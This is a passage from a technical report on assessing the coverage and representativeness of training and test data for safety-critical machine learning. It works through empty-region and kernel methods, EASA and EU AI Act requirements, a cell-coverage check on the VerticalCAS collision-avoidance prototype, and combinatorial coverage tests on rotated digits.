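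Collecting more irises might not fill this hole, because these species may not grow long, thin petals. Lemley and colleagues point out that a hole can mean that a combination is impossible or that the data are insufficient, and the search results don't show which. A hole's volume also doesn't indicate how dangerous it is, since wet nights could occupy a small corner of the cube and still carry much of the risk.

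On the Pen Digits data, the search returns the entire interior of the cube as empty. Every digit in the dataset was stretched to fill its frame, so each has at least one pen position at the edge, which puts every sample on the surface of the cube. The search becomes informative again when it uses only the first and last pen positions. It then finds that no digit ending in one particular area starts in a certain other area.

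### Regions with a single class

For classification, developers can adapt the search to find regions where all samples have the same label. To find a region of 5s in a dataset of digits, for example, the program removes every 5 and searches for an empty box, starting from where one of the removed 5s was. After the program puts the 5s back, the box contains at least one 5 and no other digits. The program then shrinks the box to fit the samples inside it, which reduces the overlap with the regions of other digits.

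In Pen Digits, one such region holds over 34% of all 5s and another over 57% of all 6s, yet each fills less than 0.5% of the cube. Testers who picked points at random would rarely test either one. They can use the boxes to create new inputs in these regions, and they should investigate if the component often outputs something other than 5 in the region of 5s.

A region can also contain a single class only because of how developers collected the data. Suppose no image from a motorway at night shows a pedestrian. The method would label this region "no pedestrian", and a detector that correctly found a driver standing beside a broken-down car would look faulty.

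### Monitoring inputs in use

The same boxes can also help detect covariate shift after a component is deployed. An input is suspicious if it falls outside the cube or inside an empty hyper-rectangle, but developers should allow a margin because an input just past a boundary is only weak evidence of shift.

To check many inputs together, developers grow a box from a point in a dense part of the training data until it holds 20% of the samples. They continue to 40%, 60% and 80%, which gives four nested boxes. They then count the new inputs in the smallest box and in each layer around it, and use a chi-squared test to compare these counts with those for the training data.

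In an invented example, 1,000 training images are split into 200 in the smallest box, 200 in each of the three layers and 200 outside the largest box. Of the next 100 inputs in use, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 fall into these five groups, from the inside out. The test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected for all ten counts, where the expected counts assume the same proportions in training and use. The total is 11.4. With five groups, a total this high would arise by chance about 2% of the time if nothing had changed, so developers should look for a shift.

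On Iris, Pen Digits and Cover Type, random samples of the training data did not routinely set off the monitor, while artificial inputs with randomly chosen feature values did, but these are easy cases. The monitor reduces each dataset to a few counts, so it can't detect a change from rain to fog if both lie in the same layer. Consecutive video frames can cause false alarms because the test assumes independent inputs. The monitor also doesn't use labels, so it can't detect concept shift.

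### Spheres, hulls and density estimates

Asudeh and colleagues use spheres instead of boxes. They define a point as covered if at least k samples lie within a distance ρ of it. With two features, they find the exact uncovered region using a Voronoi diagram that divides the plane into cells, where all points in a cell have the same k nearest samples. A point is covered only if it lies within ρ of all k of these samples, so the program only has to draw k circles per cell.

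The number of cells grows rapidly as features are added. For more than two features, Asudeh and colleagues therefore pick random points, count each point's neighbours in the dataset and train a classifier to separate covered points from uncovered ones. They double the number of points until the classifier is wrong on at most 1% of a test set. A decision tree then converts the result into readable ranges. The 1% is a share of the feature space's volume, so the classifier could still be wrong about a small region such as wet nights.

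The choice of k and ρ matters a great deal. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a k of about 30 and offer two ways to set ρ:

- *By volume.* Give the sphere, for example, twice the volume that would hold k samples if they filled the cube evenly. For a million images with ten features, ρ comes to 0.34, so two images can count as similar even if their speeds differ by a third of the whole range.
- *By result.* Adjust ρ until a chosen share of the cube, such as 10%, is uncovered. This picks out the worst gaps, but it fixes coverage at 90% in advance, so the figure says nothing about whether one dataset is better than another.

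The position of a gap also matters. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on about 11,000 points from a picture of a cat to predict whether a point is on the cat or in the background. The training data left out the points around one ear, and the classifier drew the outline straight across the gap, cutting off much of the ear. A gap in the middle of the cat's body might have done no harm.

If k is 1, the covered region is a union of spheres around the samples, so a stray sample covers as much space as one in a dense cluster. Using all samples as centres needs no training, but the program has to compute the distance from each new input to every sample. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the time for this grows with the number of samples times the number of dimensions. This is a burden for a detector that processes many images a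 second.

The convex hull needs no radius, but it includes holes in the data and gaps between clusters. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) used eight datasets to compare it with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the data. The hull overestimated the valid region, while the learned boundary followed holes and clusters and left out sparse areas. With many features, as explained earlier, the hull instead excludes almost every new input.

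Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump, or kernel, on each sample and adds the bumps up, so the estimate is high where samples are close together. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends it because, unlike hulls and simple distances, it distinguishes a point near one outlier from a point near many samples.

The weakness of estimating density by placing a bump on each sample is that the result depends on the bumps' width. Suppose there are two samples, at 0.2 and 0.8 on one feature. With bell-shaped bumps of width 0.05, the estimate at 0.5 is practically zero. With a width of 0.4, it is 14% higher at 0.5, where there are no data, than at either sample. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to estimate density from the nearest neighbours and choose a suitable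 number of neighbours for each point. Even with a perfect density estimate, any threshold on density tends to exclude valid but rare conditions first, which is a drawback for safety.

### Deriving operating conditions from data

All these methods compare the data with a space that someone has defined. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (January 2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead derive the ODD from the data. They argue that experts can often state the range of each parameter but struggle to define how parameters depend on one another, for example when weather is involved.

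Their method places a kernel on each recorded sample. The kernel's value αᵢ(x) is 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance. The kernels combine into a score for any condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two samples assign a condition the values 0.5 and 0.6 and the rest assign it 0, its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets the threshold using held-out valid samples, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them, such as 10%. Samples in dense areas get wide kernels and isolated ones get narrow kernels. If developers also supply conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby kernels until those conditions score low enough.

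Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew. The table shows the overlap between the derived region and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| True shape | Convex hull | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate blobs | 0.488 | 0.855 |
| Banana | 0.338 | 0.775 |
| Ring | 0.898 | 0.892 |

The hull does well on the ring only because the hole is small compared with the ring, and it still accepts every point in the hole. The researchers also deliberately excluded one region from the data of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, while the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples of what to exclude.

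The advantage over other density methods is much smaller. On the two-dimensional tests with 1,000 samples, the method ranked points about as well as the best alternative, from a set that included ordinary kernel density estimation. Its main benefits are that the same samples in any order always give the same ODD and that the threshold has a clear meaning. In a sparse five-dimensional test, the region at a fixed threshold depended strongly on kernel width: its overlap with the true ODD was at most 0.029 with the default width rule and up to 0.591 with a narrower kernel.

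Christensen and colleagues stress that an ODD derived from data shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes valid conditions that weren't. Checking a dataset against an ODD derived from it is also circular. If developers derive the ODD from dataset C, wet nights may fall outside it, and the dataset will then seem to cover the ODD well. A derived ODD is therefore useful for checking an expert's list of conditions, but it can't replace that list for finding gaps.

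### From pixels to learned features

None of these methods works well if every pixel is a feature. For a million greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, a box expected to hold ten images has sides of (10/1,000,000)^(1/65,536), or 0.9998, so it spans nearly the full brightness range of every pixel. The search for empty regions fails as it did on Pen Digits, because almost any image has some pixel at its darkest or brightest recorded value and so lies on the surface of the cube. Distances between images are also misleading, because moving a pedestrian a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values but hardly changes the scene.

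Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) illustrates this with dSprites, a set of artificial 64-by-64-pixel images. Each image has 4,096 pixel values, but only five things vary: the horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape of a white figure.

Input distribution coverage measures how much of this variation a set of test images reaches. It relies on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from them. Training also pushes each number towards a standard normal distribution, which makes it easy to divide into equally likely intervals. The method has four steps:

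1. A filter discards test images that look out-of-distribution compared with the training data.
2. The autoencoder compresses each remaining image. The method ignores numbers that barely vary between images, and drops images whose compressed values are very unlikely.
3. The method divides the range of each number into intervals and records which interval each image falls in.
4. It counts the combinations of t intervals that the images reach, each from a different number, and divides by the count of all feasible combinations.

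Dola and colleagues give an example with four dSprites images. The filter discards one that is entirely black. The autoencoder describes each of the other three with five numbers, and the range of each number is divided into four intervals, which gives 20 intervals in all. The three images reach 11 of them, so coverage for t = 1 is 55%. The autoencoder can also turn numbers back into images, so they used it to generate two new images that reached the nine missing intervals.

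Counting combinations of a few features at a time keeps the total manageable. With ten features of five bins each, there are 15,000 combinations of three features, compared with 9.8 million combinations of all ten, and each image covers 120 of the 15,000. However, a test set can cover every combination of three and still lack an important combination of four, such as a child on a wet road at night in front of oncoming headlights.

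The score does respond to variety. In 585 of 750 comparisons on dSprites, adding images with a new feature value raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many images without any new values. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

The most serious safety problem with using learned features is that the training data define the feature space. If the training data contain no wet nights, the filter may discard wet-night test images as out-of-distribution, and the test set can score 100% coverage without including any. The filter keeps meaningless images from inflating the score, but it can't distinguish them from real situations that the developers missed.

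People may also be unable to interpret the learned numbers. An empty interval might correspond to a mixture of brightness, camera angle and background, which gives developers little idea of what to film next. An autoencoder keeps the information that helps it rebuild the whole image, which may not include what matters for safety. To save time on ImageNet, Dola and colleagues trained their autoencoder on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, while the classifiers under test used 224 by 224. Shrinking an image that much would reduce a distant pedestrian from 20 pixels tall to about 3.

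The score also depends on the choice of autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, four autoencoders kept 11, 11, 25 and 63 informative numbers. With each number divided into 20 intervals, there are between about 1.3 million and 318 million combinations of intervals across three numbers, before the method removes infeasible ones. The same test images also received different scores with different autoencoders, so coverage percentages are comparable only if they come from the same autoencoder and settings.

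EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a similar problem in an aviation project that tested a similarity score on two identical sets of three voice recordings. The score should have been 1.0, but three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the network that converted speech to numbers produced different numbers for the same recording each time. Three other networks, tested on pairs of differently worded commands with the same meaning, gave average scores of 52%, 66% and 86%. After trying many methods on tables, images and speech, the project concluded that no single method is enough to assess whether a dataset is complete and representative.

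## What regulators require of data, and a worked check on aircraft collision avoidance

Regulators and standards bodies ask developers to show that their data are complete and representative, but do not specify the degree required. Some of these provisions are law, some are drafts and some are voluntary.

### The requirements and their legal force

The most detailed requirements are in the concept paper on machine learning that EASA published in 2024. Three of its objectives concern coverage:

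- *DM-07* asks developers to verify their data. For completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into cells, which it calls hypercubes, and counting the samples in each. For representativeness, developers should check that the samples are independent and follow the right distribution, for example with a chi-squared test.
- *DM-08* asks for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
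- *LM-16* asks developers to evaluate the trained model on all pairs of ODD parameters.

None of these objectives sets a threshold, such as the number of samples a hypercube needs or the largest mismatch EASA would accept. EASA expects a case-by-case assessment that relies heavily on expert judgement.

The concept paper is guidance that EASA intends to turn into rules. The first step is NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment from November 2025 with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in September 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

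The EU's AI Act is binding, but its data requirements do not apply yet. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Under a 2026 amendment, these obligations start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. The Act affects aircraft indirectly, through an article that amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the Act's requirements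 for high-risk systems.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, covers road vehicles. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* that it includes completeness and representativeness among nine properties of data. It leaves the boundaries of the bins to field-specific standards or, where none exist, to experts.

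*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a voluntary method for building a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Under this method, developers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. In one example, a sign reader has to deal with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, giving 16,856 combinations. According to AMLAS, most practical systems can't cover every combination, so developers should find the gaps and justify them instead of meeting a percentage.

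AMLAS also conflicts with EASA on how to choose test data. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues want a separate set of verification data, hidden from the developers, in which difficult conditions are deliberately more common than in normal operation. EASA's DM-08 requires test data to be representative.

### Counting the cells of VerticalCAS

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried to turn EASA's wording into measurements. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of completeness. A companion study on representativeness, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), compares the data with an expected distribution.

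The completeness study uses VerticalCAS, a research prototype in which neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. VerticalCAS has five inputs.

| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder, h | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
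| Time to closest approach, τ | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers of bins gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues gave the intruder's vertical rate a single bin because the intruder flew level in all their simulations. They also merged the nine previous advisories into one, because the previous advisory doesn't describe where the aircraft are or how they are moving. These two changes reduced the total to 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

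They then removed cells that they judged unable to lead to a collision. The study treats a vertical separation of 100 feet or less at the closest approach as a near mid-air collision. Since the intruder flies level, only the pilot's own aircraft can close the vertical gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can close at most 53.3τ feet, so a near collision is possible only if

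|h| − 53.3τ ≤ 100

|h| ≤ 100 + 53.3τ.

With 10 seconds left, an intruder more than 633 feet above or below is out of reach. This limit reaches the edge of the ODD, 1,500 feet, when τ = (1,500 − 100)/53.3 ≈ 26 seconds. With more time than that, the count includes every altitude in the ODD.

A further rule removes cells in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending. This rule keeps 16 of the 32 vertical rates for each combination of altitude and time that the altitude limit allows, which leaves 76,416 cells. The altitude limit must therefore keep 76,416 / 16 = 4,776 of the 6,000 combinations.

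Stefani and colleagues state that this reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. The altitude limit does so when the intruder flies level, because it allows for the fastest possible manoeuvre, but the direction rule does not. For example, if the pilot's aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute with 20 seconds left, it will descend only another 33 feet and pass 83 feet below the intruder. That is a near mid-air collision by the study's threshold, but the direction rule removes this cell. The rule also removes cells in which an aircraft that is moving away could still turn back towards the intruder in time, which the altitude limit takes into account.

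### Why 1.97 million rows fill so few cells

The data consist of 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations. Each row records the state of an encounter at one moment. A cell counts as covered if at least one row falls in it.

| | Cells | Covered cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Coverage is low because many rows fall in the same cells or in none. If the 1.97 million rows were spread uniformly at random over the 192,000 cells, only about seven cells would stay empty. But each simulated encounter produces a long run of rows, and consecutive rows often fall in the same cell. The encounters also resemble one another. Stefani and colleagues explain in the companion study that the aircraft starts its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before the closest approach, and that its vertical rate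 then depends on which of a few standard advisories it follows. Many rows were also recorded after the closest approach, when τ is negative, and these fall in no cell.

The constraints removed 69% of the covered cells but only 60% of all cells, so coverage fell. This is probably because an aircraft following an advisory spends much of the recording moving away from the intruder, and the direction rule removes those moments.

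Although the percentage is lower, the number of cells left to fill drops from 185,545 to 74,415, and the software lists them all. Developers can use the list to create new simulated encounters, run them and count again until they reach 100%, which the method requires.

The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the 2.62% figure is weak evidence of how safe VerticalCAS is. The rows also come from tests of the finished system, not from its networks' training data. An empty cell therefore marks a condition that the simulations did not test, though the networks may have learned to handle it.

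### What full coverage would leave out

Even 100% coverage would leave much of VerticalCAS untested, because the two fixed inputs can affect which advice is right. One of them, the previous advisory, is there to keep the system from switching back and forth between climbing and descending. The same positions and speeds can therefore require different advice after different advisories, but a single row in a cell tests only one of the nine possible previous advisories.

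Real intruders also climb and descend. If an intruder can do so at 3,200 feet per minute, the greatest vertical closing speed doubles, and the altitude limit reaches 1,500 feet at 13 seconds instead of 26. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the limit for this case, but their count of 76,416 applies only to level intruders. Across all five inputs, the 6,455 covered cells correspond to at most 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 cells, or about 0.1% of the original 55 million.

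EASA's LM-16 suggests a less demanding alternative, which is to check every pair of bins from two different inputs. All five inputs would give 19,280 pairs, and each row would cover ten of them, so developers could keep the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory in the check. However, whether a collision is coming depends on altitude, vertical rate and time together. A test set could contain every pair and still lack a descent at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 300 feet below with six seconds left.

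Coverage also depends on the width of the bins, which here is 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety, but in this demonstration they used equal widths within each variable. Doubling all three widths would give 24,000 cells before the constraints are applied, and the same rows would cover between 3.4% and 26.9% of them.

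Covering a cell doesn't show that the system gives the right advice there. Stefani and colleagues refer to a model of software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. A row in a cell satisfies only the first condition, so they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

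### Why the chi-squared test rejects large datasets

A dataset can have samples in every cell but in the wrong proportions. The companion study examines this problem using simulations of VerticalCAS and of HorizontalCAS, a similar prototype that gives horizontal advisories. For each input, the developers first choose a target distribution, meaning the share of samples they expect in each bin. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking it from real-world data if possible, and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or expert knowledge, in that order. Their demonstration used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

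The chi-squared test works here as it does for monitoring inputs in use. If pᵢ is the target share of bin i, qᵢ the observed share and n the number of samples, the statistic is

χ² = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.

For a given mismatch between the actual and target shares, χ² grows in proportion to n, while the limit for rejection stays the same. Suppose a feature should split evenly between two bins, and the data split 50.2% to 49.8%. With 1,000 samples, χ² is 0.016, far below the limit of 3.84 for a test at the 5% level. With 1.97 million samples it is 31.5, and the test rejects the data. The test checks whether the data could have come from exactly the target distribution, so a large enough sample can fail because of differences too small to matter.

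Stefani and colleagues applied the test to the time to closest approach in VerticalCAS. The distribution of these times is almost perfectly flat, as its target requires, but the test rejected it for every number of bins they tried. Dependence between rows from the same encounter makes this problem worse, as it does with video frames. The study did not try counting encounters instead of rows.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V

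Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with two measures of the size of the mismatch:

- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the shares match. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the study assigns each empty bin a share of one in a million.
- *Cramér's V* is √(χ²/n), or √(Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ). Dividing by n stops the value from growing with the size of the dataset.

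The researchers rate a KL divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, and 0.50 or above as a fail. For V, the corresponding limits are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. They suggest these limits themselves, since EASA sets none.

The four invented pedestrian datasets show how the measures differ. The target is the mix of conditions expected in operation: 70% dry days, 15% wet days, 12% dry nights and 3% wet nights.

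| Dataset | Combinations reached | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (matches the target) | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B (equal shares) | 4 of 4 | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| C (no wet nights) | 3 of 4 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| D (97% dry days) | 3 of 4 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The two measures rank B, C and D in opposite orders because KL divergence is high when the data lack a condition that the target includes, while V is high when a rare condition appears too often. The missing wet nights in C and D add 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.000001) = 0.31 to the divergence, but only 0.03 to χ²/n. In B, wet nights make up 25% of the images instead of 3%, which accounts for 1.61 of the total χ²/n of 2.11.

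B has the worst V of the four, although only A and B contain wet nights. Developers who follow the advice to collect more data where errors do more harm will raise V just by doing so, and a poor score in that case does not mean the component is less safe.

### Results for the two collision-avoidance systems

The table gives the reported results. The study used 100 bins for each input except the intruder's speed, which had 20.

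| Input | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VerticalCAS* | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| *HorizontalCAS* | | | | |
| Distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
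| Bearing of intruder | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

An input passes if every bin contains at least one sample and both measures are good or better. Four of the eight inputs pass. The other four have empty bins, so they fail regardless of their measures.

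Relative heading fills more than 95% of its bins but fails both measures, which is possible because coverage counts a bin as full whether it holds one row or a million. An invented example with a uniform target gives similar numbers. Suppose 5 of 100 bins are empty, one holds 55% of the rows and the other 94 share the remaining 45% equally. Coverage is 95%, but the KL divergence is 1.11. The empty bins contribute 0.46 and the 94 thinly filled ones 0.69. The distribution also fails on V, almost entirely because of the one crowded bin.

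The contribution of empty bins depends on the arbitrary share assigned to them. If that share were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the five empty bins would add 0.81 and the total would rise to 1.46. Stefani and colleagues used the same share for all inputs, which makes the inputs comparable, but the limit of 0.50 still depends on that share.

The reported V values do not match the study's formula. When the mismatch is small, χ²/n is about twice the KL divergence. For the distance to the intruder, this gives a V of about √(2 × 0.0236) = 0.22, roughly ten times the reported 0.0212. Most of the reported values fit if χ²/n is also divided by the number of bins minus one, which makes V about ten times smaller with 100 bins. A division of this kind appears in the study's discussion.

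The extra division affects the verdicts, because the limits for V come from the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions for √(χ²/n), which don't include it. Undoing the division gives V values of about 1.7 for relative altitude, 2.3 for own vertical rate and 2.8 for bearing, so all three would fail both measures. Distance would drop from excellent to moderate and no longer pass. The study attributes the disagreement between its measures to the sensitivity of KL divergence to empty bins, but the extra division accounts for much of it. The percentages of filled bins are also questionable, since 100 bins can only give whole percentages. Anyone using these figures in an application for approval would have to recalculate them first.

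### The effect of the chosen target

A representativeness score compares data with a target distribution, so good data can fail if the target is wrong. The altitude data lie mostly within 500 feet of the pilot's aircraft, while the target, an assumed normal distribution, spreads across the whole range from 2,800 feet below to 2,800 feet above. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes, and that the broad target partly explains why the data failed.

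The choice of width can decide the result. For two normal distributions with the same centre, the KL divergence is

ln(σ_data/σ_target) + σ_target²/(2σ_data²) − ½,

where σ is the standard deviation. If the observed altitudes had a standard deviation of 400 feet, a target of 900 feet would give 1.22, a clear fail. A target of 500 feet would give 0.06, which counts as good. An expert could defend either width if nobody has measured real encounters.

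The uniform target for bearing is also doubtful, because it calls for as many intruders directly behind the aircraft as directly ahead. In the study, the pilot's aircraft flies at 865 feet per second and the intruder at no more than 868. An intruder directly behind could therefore close the distance by at most 3 feet per second, or 165 feet in the 55 seconds that the ODD covers, so few dangerous encounters can begin with the intruder in that position.

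A pass can be equally uninformative. The simulator records at a fixed rate as the time to closest approach counts down, so the recorded times are bound to be almost uniformly distributed. The excellent scores for this input reflect that fixed rate and don't show that the encounters resemble real ones.

The study also checks each input separately, which can miss gaps in the combinations of inputs. Suppose 1,000 pedestrian images consist of 670 dry days, 180 wet days, 150 dry nights and no wet nights. The images are 85% day and 15% night, and 82% dry and 18% wet, exactly as in the expected mix. KL divergence and V are therefore both zero for each feature, even though wet nights are missing. Stefani and colleagues look for such gaps in the completeness check, which they run after the representativeness check.

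In the published demonstrations, however, the two checks use different ODDs. The completeness study covers relative altitudes up to 1,500 feet above or below and times up to 60 seconds, while the representativeness study covers up to 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Filling every empty cell can also over-represent rare conditions, as in dataset B. Developers could avoid this by keeping two test sets, a representative one for estimating the average error rate and a complete one for finding faults.

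### Uncertainty in representativeness scores

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address the problem that nobody knows the true target. They argue that a representativeness score should be an interval, because developers have to infer the distribution of real conditions from limited observations. Their estimate of how often a condition occurs combines a prior expectation with observed counts:

estimated share = (s × m + c) / (s + N).

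Here m is the share experts expect, c is the number of times the condition appears in N observations, and s is the weight of the experts' opinion, expressed as a number of observations. The right weight is uncertain, so s ranges from 5 to 20. If experts expect 3% of encounters to happen on wet nights and none of 50 observed encounters did, the estimated share lies between 0.27% and 0.86%.

They then compare these estimates with the shares in a set of test scenarios, using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Their example has 1,600 artificial scenarios in 32 categories, formed from two options each for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. The distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they concluded that the scenarios were highly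 representative.

The example doesn't support that conclusion. The scenarios deliberately include extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic, so they should differ noticeably from normal driving. The reported distances rise almost exactly in proportion to s/(s + 1,600), which is the pattern the formula produces if the 1,600 scenarios also serve as the observations of real driving. In that case the calculation compares the scenarios with a slightly altered copy of themselves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list the dependence between the two distributions as a problem for future work, and note that shared data can hide shared biases.

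The interval reflects doubt about how much weight the experts' opinion deserves, but not the chance that 50 observations happened to miss a condition. If none of 50 independent encounters happened on a wet night, the true share of such encounters could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, far above the interval's upper limit of 0.86%.

Reporting a range would still improve on the single scores for VerticalCAS. In the altitude example, the KL divergence ranges from 0.06 to 1.22 across plausible targets. An assessor who saw that range would know that whether the dataset passes depends on the assumed target, and that records of real encounters are needed to settle the question.

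## Whether coverage scores and shift detectors predict errors

The checks on VerticalCAS compared its data with a list of cells and with target distributions, but did not test whether the system gave worse advice where the data scored badly. Researchers have looked for such a link in other systems, mostly image classifiers, using scores that count feature combinations or active neurons, measures of diversity, and detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs.

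### Counting combinations of features

Software testers count combinations because most software faults involve interactions between only two to four components. If D_t is the set of combinations of t feature values in dataset D, and U_t is the set of all valid combinations, the t-way combinatorial coverage of D is

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where the bars mean the number of members. Set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) compares two datasets with each other instead:

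SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|.

This is the share of T's combinations that are missing from S. It is 0 if S contains all of them and 1 if S contains none.

In an invented example, the developers of the pedestrian detector record light, road surface and the distance to the nearest person for each image. They train it on three images: a dry day with a person nearby, a wet day with a person far away, and a dry night with a person far away. In use, the detector receives two images: a wet night with a person nearby and a dry night with a person far away.

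| Features | Pairs in training | Pairs in use | Only in use | Only in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, road | day–dry, day–wet, night–dry | night–wet, night–dry | night–wet | day–dry, day–wet |
| Light, distance | day–near, day–far, night–far | night–near, night–far | night–near | day–near, day–far |
| Road, distance | dry–near, wet–far, dry–far | wet–near, dry–far | wet–near | dry–near, wet–far |
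| Total | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 | 6 |

The training images include every individual value but only 9 of the 12 pairs, so their 2-way coverage is 75%. They lack 3 of the 6 pairs that appear in the new images seen in use, which gives an SDCC of 50%. In the reverse comparison, the new images lack 6 of the 9 training pairs, or 67%. The first figure measures how much of the new data is unfamiliar. The second can be high just because the new images are few or similar to one another.

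### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested SDCC on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images from MNIST and then tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images for each angle. They described each image by four features:

- the digit itself;
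- whether the digit has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do;
- the average brightness, in four bins;
- the image's region in a map learned by an autoencoder, which they divided into 25 squares.

Each image therefore has six pairs of feature values. An image counts as uncovered if at least one of its pairs never occurs in the upright data.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated data | Rotated pairs missing from upright data | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
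|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 21% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 32% | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the pairs carry some information about errors. Cody and colleagues also report that SDCC correlates with accuracy, but the correlation holds in only one direction. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated data rose steadily as accuracy fell. The share of rotated pairs missing from the upright data, the direction a safety engineer would care about, was 0.07 at both 15 and 75 degrees, although accuracy was 0.95 at 15 degrees and 0.20 at 75.

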